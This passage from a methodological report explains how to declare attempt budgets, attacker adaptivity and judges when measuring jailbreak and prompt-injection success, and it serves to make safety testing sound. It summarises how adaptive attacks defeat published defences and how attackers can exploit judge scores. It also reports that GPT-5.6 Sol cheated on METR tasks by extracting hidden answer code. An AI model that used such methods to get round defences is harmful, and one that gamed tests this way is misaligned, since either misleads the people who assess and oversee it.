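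Early stopping also makes the record depend on one judge. Suppose each goal is allowed ten attempts, and the judge wrongly counts the second attempt at one goal as a success. The other eight attempts are never made, so nobody learns whether one of them would have produced a real success. If an expert later rejects the verdict, that goal has had two attempts while others have had ten. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a judge that controls stopping can affect which responses a second judge later assesses. More attempts also give the judge more chances to count a harmless response as a success.

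In tests of ability, "stopped early" can instead mean that sampling stopped once the estimate was precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, the UK AI Security Institute's software for doing this. For example, the user might require the 97% credible interval (the range that contains the true rate with 97% probability under the statistical model) to be less than five percentage points wide. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned runs of each, this rule would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs. The scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average.

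A rule of this kind could stop too soon when successes are rare, so if the measured rate falls below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is and continues for longer. The nine tests never triggered this safeguard, because their lowest rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. The software suits an evaluator who wants the average success rate per attempt, but not one who wants to know whether any of ten attempts will succeed, because it may stop before the tenth.

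### Rankings that change with the budget

The budget can affect which attack looks best as well as how high the rates are. In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues applied eight attacks to three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They judged the results in three ways: a search for set refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the scoring instructions of an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT.

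The procedures often gave different results. An attack that translates requests into less widely used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, but in 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. The researchers looked at the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

They then changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. The first attack, which places the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% of the goals with one response per goal and on 66% with five. The second, the rewording attack, succeeded on 64% with five branches and on 16% with a single branch of up to five rewordings. Rewording led by 32 percentage points under the original budgets, but the story attack led by 50 points under the new ones.

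The number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal, because the rewording attack lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its responses, as the researchers acknowledge. They also didn't repeat the complete experiment, and with 50 goals, each goal counts for two percentage points. But the story attack's result fits the earlier argument that some goals are harder than others. If all the goals were equally hard, five independent attempts, each with a 32% chance of success, would give 85%, compared with the 66% observed.

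Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that makes random changes to letters and one that uses a specially trained model. With both methods unchanged, the trained attacker did better with one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A report that gave results for only one of these budgets would support the wrong choice of attack for anyone interested in the other.

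### Asking the same question again

An attack with many attempts may succeed because of its method or because of the number of attempts. To tell which, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the original request unchanged as many times as the attack is allowed, with the same target settings. An attack allowed five responses per goal would have a baseline of five unchanged requests, and evaluators should also report the result for one.

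Repetition alone can be effective. In the study's main experiment, Llama 2 answered each of the 50 unchanged requests once, with no successes. When the researchers sampled 100 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.8, a common default, half of the requests had at least one success, as judged by Qwen3-30B. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. The phrase search put it at 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent answers that contained no refusal.

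None of the eight attacks had achieved more than 30% on Llama 2 with Qwen3-30B as the judge. But the attacks had between one and 25 responses per goal and the baseline had 100, so this doesn't show that repetition is the better attack. The researchers' test isn't the matched comparison they recommend, although it does show why one is necessary.

Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar result with 160 requests from a published comparison of attacks. In that comparison, 31% of the requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B when sent once, unchanged, and 88% succeeded with the best attack, which had about 50 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unchanged request 50 times, 83% succeeded. The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, because they used a different judge and a very high temperature of 2.0, and some of the requests weren't clearly harmful. But most of the other attacks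 in the comparison scored below 60% on this model, and it is doubtful whether they did better than repetition.

For the invented evaluation, the baseline would send each goal's request unchanged up to ten times, with the same judge and stopping rule. If this succeeded on 40 of the 200 goals, the attacker model's rewriting would have contributed little to the 46 successes. If it succeeded on only ten, most of the 46 would depend on the attacker model.

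### Choosing a budget

Evaluators should begin with what a real attacker could do. CAISI recommends testing with several attempts where an attacker can repeat an attack at little cost. The budget is the smaller of the two limits that matter most: the number of attempts an attacker would pay for and the number they could make before someone stops them.

If an attempt costs five cents, an attacker with $100 can pay for 2,000 attempts. But if the service suspends an account after about five suspicious requests and the attacker can open only four accounts, the limit is about 20. An attacker running an open model on their own computer can't be suspended and is limited only by time and computing costs. For a hijacking attack by email, the limit may be how many messages the attacker can send before a user or a filter notices.

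An evaluator divides attempts among 200 goals, but a real attacker with 20 attempts may care about only one goal and can use them all on it. The budget for each goal should therefore match the attacker's whole budget.

Using the success rate within *k* attempts to measure risk also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. An attacker who tricks an agent into transferring money will see the money arrive, but one who asks for a dangerous recipe and gets ten different answers may have no safe way to tell which is correct. In the second case, the share of single attempts that succeed may be closer to the real risk than the share of goals achieved at least once.

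A realistic budget often has more attempts than the evaluators can run. Feng and colleagues predict the success rate at a larger budget by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how the success probability varies between requests, to the results from a smaller one. They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, and the largest average error for any combination of attack, target and judge was 6 points. Inserting each request's observed rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12 points, mainly because the formula then predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

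They can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to break 95% of the goals. In three examples, they used 200 attempts per request to predict totals of 466, 382 and 197. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Predictions from much smaller budgets are riskier. In the invented evaluation, two patterns fit the first ten attempts about equally well. In the earlier pattern, 61 goals have a 13% chance per attempt and the rest have none, so the success rate can never exceed 30.5%. In the other, the goals' chances follow a Beta distribution, which predicts a success rate of roughly 54% after 100 attempts. Ten attempts per goal can't show which is right, because a goal with a 1% chance usually fails all ten, just as an impossible one does. The method also assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to an attacker that learns. Evaluators should label any such figure as a prediction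 and keep it separate from what they measured.

Evaluators should choose the attempt budget before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer could stop at three attempts because the attack success rate still looked low, and a researcher who designed the attack could continue until it looked high. Ulurmak and Kurban call for reporting results at attempt budgets set in advance.

### The fields to declare

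Six fields cover the attempt budget. For the invented evaluation, the entries would be:

- Unit: one attempt is one complete conversation with the target, ending in one output that the judge scores. There are no parallel branches.
- Maximum: ten attempts per goal, a limit the evaluators set before the run.
- Stopping rule: work on a goal ends at the first attempt that the judge marks as a success, or after ten. If a request fails for technical reasons, the software sends it again, and the failed request doesn't count as an attempt.
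- Attempts used: 1,739 in total, of which 199 went to the 46 goals with a success and 1,540 to the other 154.
- Success at several budgets: 4.0% of goals within one attempt, 10.5% within three, 15.5% within five and 23.0% within ten, with the result of the repeated-request baseline at the same budgets.
- Confidence intervals: 17% to 29% for the rate within ten attempts, and an interval for each smaller budget, with the method used to calculate them.

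The intervals should treat the goal as the unit of sampling. The 1,739 attempts are not independent, because attempts at the same goal tend to have similar results. The simple method behind the table becomes unreliable when the rate is close to zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 2% to 8% for the first attempt instead of 1% to 7%. Even if no attempt had succeeded on any of the 200 goals, the true success rate for goals of this kind could be as high as about 1.5%.

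## How to declare the attacker and its adaptivity

The attempt budget limits how many times the attacker can try, but not how well it uses each attempt. The label "adaptive" is too broad to describe that, so a report should state where the attacks came from and what the attacker could learn about the target.

Declaring the attacker and its adaptivity matters most when the success rate is low, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the target is hard to attack or the attacker was weak.

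### Five kinds of attack

| Source of the attacks | What a low success rate supports | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed public set | The target resists these known attacks | That it resists new ones, or that its developer didn't train it on this set |
| Attacks tuned on other models | Attacks built elsewhere seldom carry over to this target | That someone with access to the target would also fail |
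| Attacks tuned on this target and tested on held-out goals | The attackers found no reusable attack with the effort they declare | That an attack written for one particular goal would fail |
| Attacks revised during the run from the target's responses | This attacker seldom succeeds with this feedback and budget | That a stronger attacker or a larger budget would also fail |
| People working freely against the target | These people had little success in the time they spent | That more skilled people would fail, or that every goal received serious effort |

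If an evaluation combines several of these, the report should name each one. In the invented evaluation, the evaluators tuned the attacker model's instructions on this target before the run, and during the run the attacker read the target's responses and revised its next attempt.

Results from a fixed set of attacks can be badly misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% against most of them. Some of the tests used AgentDojo, the framework from CAISI's hijacking experiments. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. An automated search, in which an attacker model rewrote earlier attacks after reading the target's responses,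 succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

However, the search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, whereas a fixed attack is normally tried once. Some of the gain may therefore come from repetition. The median successful search used 58 queries, so a fair control would be to send the standard attack 58 times.

Attacks tuned on other models can also miss serious weaknesses. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 hijacking attacks that had succeeded in a public competition and reran them on all 13 models tested there. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator with only those attacks would have reported a 0% success rate against Claude, yet people who attacked it directly had succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 44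 attacks that had worked on Claude succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A report on transferred attacks should name the model they came from, because attacks that defeat a weak model are poor evidence of how secure a stronger one is.

### Development and test goals

When evaluators tune an attack on some goals and test it on others, they measure how well it works on new goals of the kind they held back. CAISI's red team held back user tasks, so the rise in attack success from 11% to 81% is good evidence that the new attacks work when the user asks for something else, but weaker evidence that they work for malicious tasks the team hadn't worked on.

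Separating development goals from test goals also does little to prevent tuning on the test goals if some goals in one set nearly duplicate goals in the other. If one development goal is a fake bank login page and one test goal is a fake shop login page, an attack tuned on the first has practically been tuned on the second.

The search by Nasr and colleagues had no such split. It worked on each scenario separately and counted a success if any of its queries led the agent to carry out the malicious task. This is legitimate because the tuning queries were themselves the attempts. Evaluators understate the budget if they tune on the test goals and don't count the tuning. If the evaluators in the invented example had made 50 trial attempts at each of the 200 goals, kept the most promising approach and then reported "up to ten attempts", the real budget would have been up to 60 attempts per goal.

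They avoided this by tuning the attacker's instructions on 40 separate goals, and they stopped changing them before the attacker saw any of the 200.

### What the attacker sees and knows

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. The attacker may see only the target's output text, or may also see the probabilities the target assigned to possible tokens. With full access, it can use the target's weights and internal calculations to work out which changes to the input would help the attack. Evaluators also decide whether to show the attacker anything from the defences or the judge. When Nasr and colleagues tested filters that screen for attacks, for example, their attacker received each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Few real attackers would see that score, so the result is better evidence of whether someone can defeat the filter than of how often outsiders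 will.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter as much as feedback. MELON is a defence that runs an agent twice, the second time with a different user request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. On one open model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with the published paper and the code. A report that gives only the first figure should state that the figure assumes an uninformed attacker, because anyone can read the paper.

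Giving the attacker the final judge's scores can inflate the measured success rate, because the attacker will keep any wording that raises the scores. Some wordings raise them by bringing the target closer to complying, but others only make it write something the judge mistakes for compliance. Suppose each attempt at a hard goal has a 1% chance of real success, and the judge wrongly accepts about 1% of the failures. About half of the counted successes are then real. If the attacker finds a wording that leads the judge to accept 10% of the failures, only about one in eleven counted successes is real. This can happen even if the attacker knows nothing about the judge except its scores.

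Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against a defence called StruQ, giving it a high score if the target was likely to produce a set phrase. The attacker soon learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it but provided no evidence about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none of the reported successes exploited the scoring.

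Evaluators can reduce the problem by using one judge for feedback and another for the final count. In the AgentDojo search, a critic model gave the attacker scores from 1 to 10, while AgentDojo's own check decided whether the agent had carried out the malicious task. Two language models may make the same mistakes, though, so this works best when the final judge is a different kind of judge from the one giving feedback.

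An attacker still gets some of this feedback when the scores are withheld. In the invented evaluation, work on a goal stops at the first success, so an attacker that gets another attempt can infer that the judge rejected the previous one. This is much less information than a score, but the report should mention it.

### Attackers that refuse or drift

An attacker model may also refuse to attack, since developers train most commercial models to turn down such requests. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so he trained a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B to be the attacker.

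ADVERSA tested this attacker against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued five goals against each target, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. It received the target's replies but not the judges' scores. Three judge models rated each reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the attack succeeded if the median was at least 4. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second, after the attacker had presented the request as security training.

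With only fifteen conversations, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 52%, even if the conversations are independent. The attack succeeded in two conversations with Claude and in one with each of the other targets, so one different outcome could have erased the gap. The attacker may also have trained on some of the test goals, because its training data and the goals came from the same three public benchmarks. Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating any of the results as a stable property of a model.

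Even after the special training, the study's attacker refused three times to write a message, always in conversations with Gemini. Gemini received nothing in those rounds, so it faced fewer attacks than it appeared to. The paper describes the loss as three of ten possible turns, but its table of rounds implies about 41 turns, which would make the loss roughly 7%. This probably had little effect on Gemini's result.

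More refusals by the attacker could distort the result. Suppose the attacker in the invented evaluation had refused every attempt at 20 of the 200 goals. The target would have faced attacks on only 180 goals, and the 46 successes would be 25.6% of those instead of 23% of all 200. The error is harder to notice if the software passes the attacker's refusal to the target as an attack, because the target then replies harmlessly and the judge records a failed attempt.

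Drift, in which the attacker gradually abandons its goal, has the same effect. Owiredu-Ashley saw it in 30-turn trial runs. After about 15 turns, the attacker began to copy the target's helpful tone, and by the end it was thanking the target for its insights. The attacker had trained only on single messages, and the long, polite conversation probably led it away from the behavior it had learned. For the main experiment, he cut the conversations to ten rounds and instructed the attacker not to compliment the target or copy its tone.

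In the conversations where the attack failed, the scores tended to settle near refusal in the later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the targets may have recognised the attack and become more resistant, but an attacker that was running out of ideas or starting to drift would produce the same pattern. Evaluators would have to read the attacker's messages as well as the target's replies to tell these explanations apart.

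### What a human attempt means

Human attackers bring ideas that automated attackers may miss, but human effort is harder to quantify. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises the competition behind the transfer results above, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition, and CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several of the models' developers took part in the research.

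Dziemian and colleagues report 464 participants and 271,588 chats. In each chat, a participant tried one attack on one model and saw the response. Participants could then submit the attack for judging. They did so 67,634 times, and 8,648 submissions succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and hide it from the user.

The published success rates divide successes by chats, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. Chats better reflect the attacker's effort, but nobody judged the chats that participants didn't submit, so a success that a participant overlooked would count as a failure. The researchers also removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario, so someone who sent the same text 20 times could appear to have made one attempt.

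Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack and stopped when they liked, so none of these figures is a limit on attempts per goal. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 chats each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 chats, but attackers still succeeded in 35% of its scenarios. The model's scenarios received an average of about 320 chats each, though some surely received far fewer.

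Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack, but that claim seems too strong. They make it because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers would seldom know so much. However, many participants were inexperienced or made little effort, which lowers the rates, and a skilled team with the same information might well have done better.

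Prizes also affect where people spend their effort. In an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts, Gray Swan (2025) ranked participants by unique successes, and the five leaders tied at 924. Repeating a success presumably didn't improve a participant's rank, which gave them a reason to try something else. OpenAI's o3 was added near the end and received only 13,958 chats, compared with 110,089 for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the people attacking it probably had weeks of practice.

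The success rate reported for human red teamers also depends on whether evaluators count the group or the individual. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with a human red-teaming competition they ran, using 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

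Success rates per human submission can even make a defence look harmful when it isn't. On one AgentDojo task in the same competition, participants succeeded with 9.3% of their submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter and 23.8% with one. A filter that screens out attacks is unlikely to have made the model so much easier to hijack. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or participants practised on the unfiltered version before trying the filtered one.

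For human testing, the report should replace the attempt budget with a record of how many people took part, how the evaluators chose and paid them, how many hours they worked and how much of that time went to each goal. If the testing was a competition, the report should also give its dates and edition. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has run its hijacking competition repeatedly, most recently in August 2026, and the organisers planned new scenarios and models for each round.

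### The fields to declare

For the invented evaluation, the entries on the attacker would be:

- Source of the attacks: an attacker model revises each attempt during the run. The evaluators had tuned its instructions on this target.
- Attacker: the model's name and dated version, its full instructions, a temperature of 1.0 and the maximum length of its messages.
- Feedback: the target's full responses to earlier attempts at the same goal, including refusals. The attacker sees no judge scores or internal data, but it can infer that earlier attempts failed.
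- Knowledge of the defences: only what the target's developer has published.
- Development and test goals: 40 goals for tuning and 200 for the test, with no overlap or near-duplicates.
- People: two engineers with experience of red teaming spent 30 hours on the instructions. Nobody intervened during the run.
- Attacker failures: the attacker refused 64 times. The software asked again each time until it wrote an attack, and no refusal reached the target or counted as an attempt. The evaluators read 100 attempts by hand and found three in which the attacker had drifted from the goal.

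Evaluators may have good reasons to withhold the attacks themselves, but they can fill in most of these fields without printing a single one.

### Comparing targets that faced different attacks

Adaptive testing makes models harder to compare. If the attacker changes its approach for each target, a difference in success rates may come from the attacks instead of the targets. A fixed set of attacks avoids this because every target receives the same texts.

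The same attacks aren't equally hard for every model to resist. When Dziemian and colleagues turned the competition's successful attacks into a fixed set, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of them, fewer than Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). In the live competition, Gemini had been the easiest model to attack by a wide margin. The ranking from the fixed set depends partly on which models the attacks originally succeeded against, and most came from attacks on the weaker models.

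A fixed set of attacks may also fail to separate the targets. Nasr and colleagues tested four models behind a filter called PIGuard. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on each, so the models looked equally safe. The adaptive search succeeded 49% to 71% of the time.

Evaluators can instead keep the procedure and resources the same and let the attacks differ. Each target would face the same attacker model, with the same instructions, feedback and limit on attempts. If people tune the attack, they should spend the same time on each target. Tuning an attacker for 30 hours on one model and not at all on another would make the first model look weaker. Evaluators also need to run the attack several times on each target, because the search by Nasr and colleagues varied a lot from run to run. For human testers, Nasr and colleagues suggest requiring the same number of attempts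 from everyone at every scenario.

Even with equal resources, an attacker can suit some targets better than others. ADVERSA used the same attacker throughout, and that attacker refused only in conversations with Gemini. Evaluators can partly check for this by trying the attacks they developed for each target on the others. If the attacks that work on model A usually work on model B, but those that work on B seldom work on A, then B is probably the weaker model. If each set works only on its own target, the success rates may reflect how well the attacker suited each model more than which model is safer.

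This kind of comparison supports the claim that A failed less often than B under the same attacker, effort and budget, which is narrower than the claim that A is safer than B. That result is closer to what a buyer or regulator needs to know than a ranking on attacks that both developers could have trained against. A fixed set of attacks is still worth running as well, because it takes few resources to check for known weaknesses this way and other laboratories can repeat the test.

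## How to declare the judge

Two targets can face equally strong attacks and still get different success rates because different judges counted the successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave the same 596 responses to four automated judges. Three people had already labelled each response, and by majority vote about 45% were harmful. The error rates Gao reports imply that the judges would have put the attack success rate at 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%.

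### What a model's name leaves out

Knowing which model served as the judge may not be enough for another team to rebuild the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judging methods with human labels on 330 responses, none of which was an outright refusal. Five of the methods ran on the same language model at the same temperature and differed only in their instructions and in how they turned the model's answers into a verdict. JADES, which splits each goal into weighted questions and scores the response on each, wrongly accepted 3.9% of the failed attacks. The method from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test of attacks on chatbots, produces one overall verdict. Mu's figures imply that it wrongly accepted about 12%. CAISI noticed a similar sensitivity to instructions in the reviewer models it used to look for cheating.

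The judge's instructions and the score threshold together define success. JADES scores run from 0 to 1, and Mu counted any score of 0.25 or higher as a success, which includes partial answers. With a threshold of 0.75, only complete answers would have counted.

Small details of the scale can also change whether a response counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues gave their judge model the StrongREJECT instructions, which call for two ratings from 1 to 5, for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the answer is. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores (*s* + *c* − 2)/8. Two ratings of 3 therefore give exactly 0.5, which is not a success because the score has to exceed 0.5. If someone forgot to rescale the ratings and divided their sum by ten, the same response would score 0.6 and count as a success. The rescaling is easy to leave out of a write-up, and Nguyen and colleagues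 note that it is missing from the equation in the thesis behind their study.

One judge can be stricter than another on some attacks and more lenient on others, so readers can't adjust for an unfamiliar judge by assuming that it always errs in the same direction. In the same study, a classifier trained on human preferences found no successes in 150 cases of the fictional-story attack, while the judge model found 56. For the translation attack, the classifier found 94 and the judge model only four.

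The report also needs to state what the judge saw. Gao's judges read only the first 512 tokens of each response, so they would have missed anything harmful that came later. If a judge reads only an agent's final message, it can credit the agent with an action that the agent only claimed to take. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) graded customer-service agents on their replies and also checked which tools they had used and what had changed in the database. For four systems, grading the replies alone overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

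A judge model may return no verdict. It may refuse to process harmful text, which is why Mu chose a model without the usual refusals. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that some judge models returned empty answers because they had used up their token limit on reasoning. If the software records an empty answer as a failed attack, the target looks safer than it is. If it drops the case, the success rate covers only the responses that the judge could grade. Banerjee and colleagues report the share of tasks with a valid grade separately from the success rate, so readers can see how many grades are missing.

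### When the scoring rule decides the result

An evaluation may also produce an outcome that the judge's instructions don't cover. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, faced this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

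METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the cheating cases left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise. A single figure published without a definition of cheating would have been close to meaningless. METR published all three figures with its definition, and it considers none of them robust.

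This was a test of ability, but safety evaluators face the same choice, for instance when an agent attempts a malicious task and a software fault stops it. They should write the rule before they see how it affects the rate. If they find a new kind of case during the run, they can follow METR's example and report the rate under each reasonable rule.

### Repeated verdicts

Sampling settings affect judges as they affect targets. In *The Great Pretender* (May 2026), Monteuuis and colleagues varied these settings for four attacks, five open target models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The symbols in the paper need some care:

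- k_eval is the number of harmful verdicts in a row that a finished attack must receive in the final evaluation.
- θ_eval is the judge's temperature in the final evaluation.
- k_gen is the number of harmful verdicts in a row that a candidate attack must receive during the search before the software accepts it.
- θ_gen is the judge's temperature during the search.
- T is the target's temperature, at either stage.

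k_gen is a standard that candidates must meet, although the paper sometimes calls it a "generation budget". The actual budget is separate and allows the repeated-sampling attack up to 10,000 candidates.

Raising k_eval from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. Raising k_gen from 1 to 10 increased the final rate by 12 to 30 points, because only attacks with clearly harmful results passed the search. The judge's temperature mattered most. For one attack with k_eval at 10, the rate fell from 86% at temperature 0 to 32% at temperature 1. The paper's introduction describes this 54-point change as inflation of a single-verdict rate, but the detailed results show a fall under the ten-verdict rule.

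Even a fairly consistent judge can produce such a large fall. If the judge marks a response as harmful 90% of the time, the response has a 35% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row (0.9¹⁰). At temperature 0, the number of verdicts made no difference, which suggests that each repetition rejudged the same stored response rather than testing whether the attack would work a second time.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single harmful verdict overstates success, and recommend requiring more than five in a row. Their experiment can't establish this because they didn't compare the verdicts with human labels. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row removes chance false positives, but it also removes real successes. A judge that recognises a real success 95% of the time would confirm it ten times in a row in only 60% of cases. The precision of the results is also unclear,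 because the paper refers to ten test prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. The experiment does show that the declaration should include k_eval and the judge's temperature.

Repetition can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judge models choose the better of two answers and showed them each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts whenever the researchers repeated the test, yet both clearly favoured one position, regardless of which answer was in it.

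Evaluators can also mistake saved replies for consistency. Anand found that the service he used had answered 99.8% of his repeated requests by resending a saved copy of the earlier reply. He noticed only because the copies had the same identification numbers as the originals.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can count a harmless response as a success or reject a harmful one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. In the invented evaluation, human reviewers later confirm 30 successes among the 1,739 attempts. A judge that rejected every response would agree with the reviewers about 98% of the time while missing all 30 successes.

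Three other measures are more informative. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the judge accepts. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that it accepts. Precision is the share of its accepted responses that are real successes. Gao's results for the four judges were:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate (human labels: 45%) |
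|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses, missed few of them but labelled too many harmless responses as harmful. The other three judges, general language models given written instructions, missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful responses.

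Gao then added harmless-looking text around responses that each judge had correctly marked as harmful, leaving the harmful part unchanged. At least one of these framings reversed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for the general models and in 3.4% for the classifier. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, found that all 80 responses were still harmful. The classifier was more vulnerable to a method that used its internal weights, which reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

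These results probably understate how well the best current general models can judge. All three models tested were small, Gao didn't tune their instructions, and two of them had marked only 47 and 16 responses correctly, so their reversal rates are imprecise. The classifier may also have had an advantage, because the test responses came from the set its developers had used to validate it. In Mu's comparison, two methods based on a general model did better than the same classifier.

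A judge's error rates also vary with the material it judges. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly labelled about 16% of harmless responses as harmful, while *JailbreakBench* measured 26.8% on a set that included harmless examples designed to resemble harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges on attacks, target models or requests that differed from those they were validated on. Monteuuis and colleagues summarise its finding as average accuracy only slightly better than chance. Evaluators should therefore measure a judge's errors on responses from their own run, because the error rates originally published for the judge may not apply.

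### Correcting a single-attempt rate

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can estimate the real success rate from the observed one. Let *θ* be the real share of successes, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The judge accepts a fraction *t* of the real successes and a fraction *f* of everything else, so the observed rate is:

*p* = *tθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives:

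*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. In the invented evaluation, the judge accepted 4% of the first attempts. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimate is (0.04 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 3.4%.

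For judges that accept too much, Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works on the responses used to measure the precision but can fail badly elsewhere, because precision depends on how common real successes are. Suppose the HarmBench classifier kept the error rates from Gao's test but only 5% of the responses were harmful. It would label 20% of them harmful. Multiplying by the 83.5% precision from that test would give 17%, whereas the formula with *t* and *f* would recover the true 5%.

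The corrected estimate is negative when the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a judge that compares scientific reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. The estimate also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the estimate's variance grows in proportion to 1/(*t* − *f*)², according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

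Evaluators have to estimate *t* and *f* themselves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled, and includes the resulting uncertainty in the confidence interval. The sample usually has to be large to give precise estimates. For example, the judge of scientific reviews wrongly accepted 3 of 94 negative cases, which is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere between about 1% and 9%.

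### How false positives accumulate

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds harmless, but it applies to every attempt. Suppose the target is perfectly safe, so that every response is harmless. If the judge's errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts applies to them too, with *f* in place of *p*. The chance that the judge wrongly marks a goal as a success within *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

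For *f* = 1% and ten attempts, this is 9.6%. The invented evaluation would report about 19 successes on 200 goals against a target that never did anything wrong. With three attempts, it would report about six. So when a success rate rises with more attempts, part of the rise can come from the judge's errors.

Published false-positive rates are often higher than 1%. The most accurate method in Mu's comparison wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures in a set of responses that included refusals. If that rate applied here, the judge would wrongly mark 45% of the goals as achieved within ten attempts.

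Those calculations are probably too pessimistic for a safe target, which would mostly give plain refusals that are easy to judge. Errors also tend to cluster. If the judge's 1% average error rate came from a 10% rate on 20 of the 200 goals and no errors on the others, the judge would wrongly mark about 13 goals instead of 19. But the error rate can rise during a run if the attacker sees the judge's scores.

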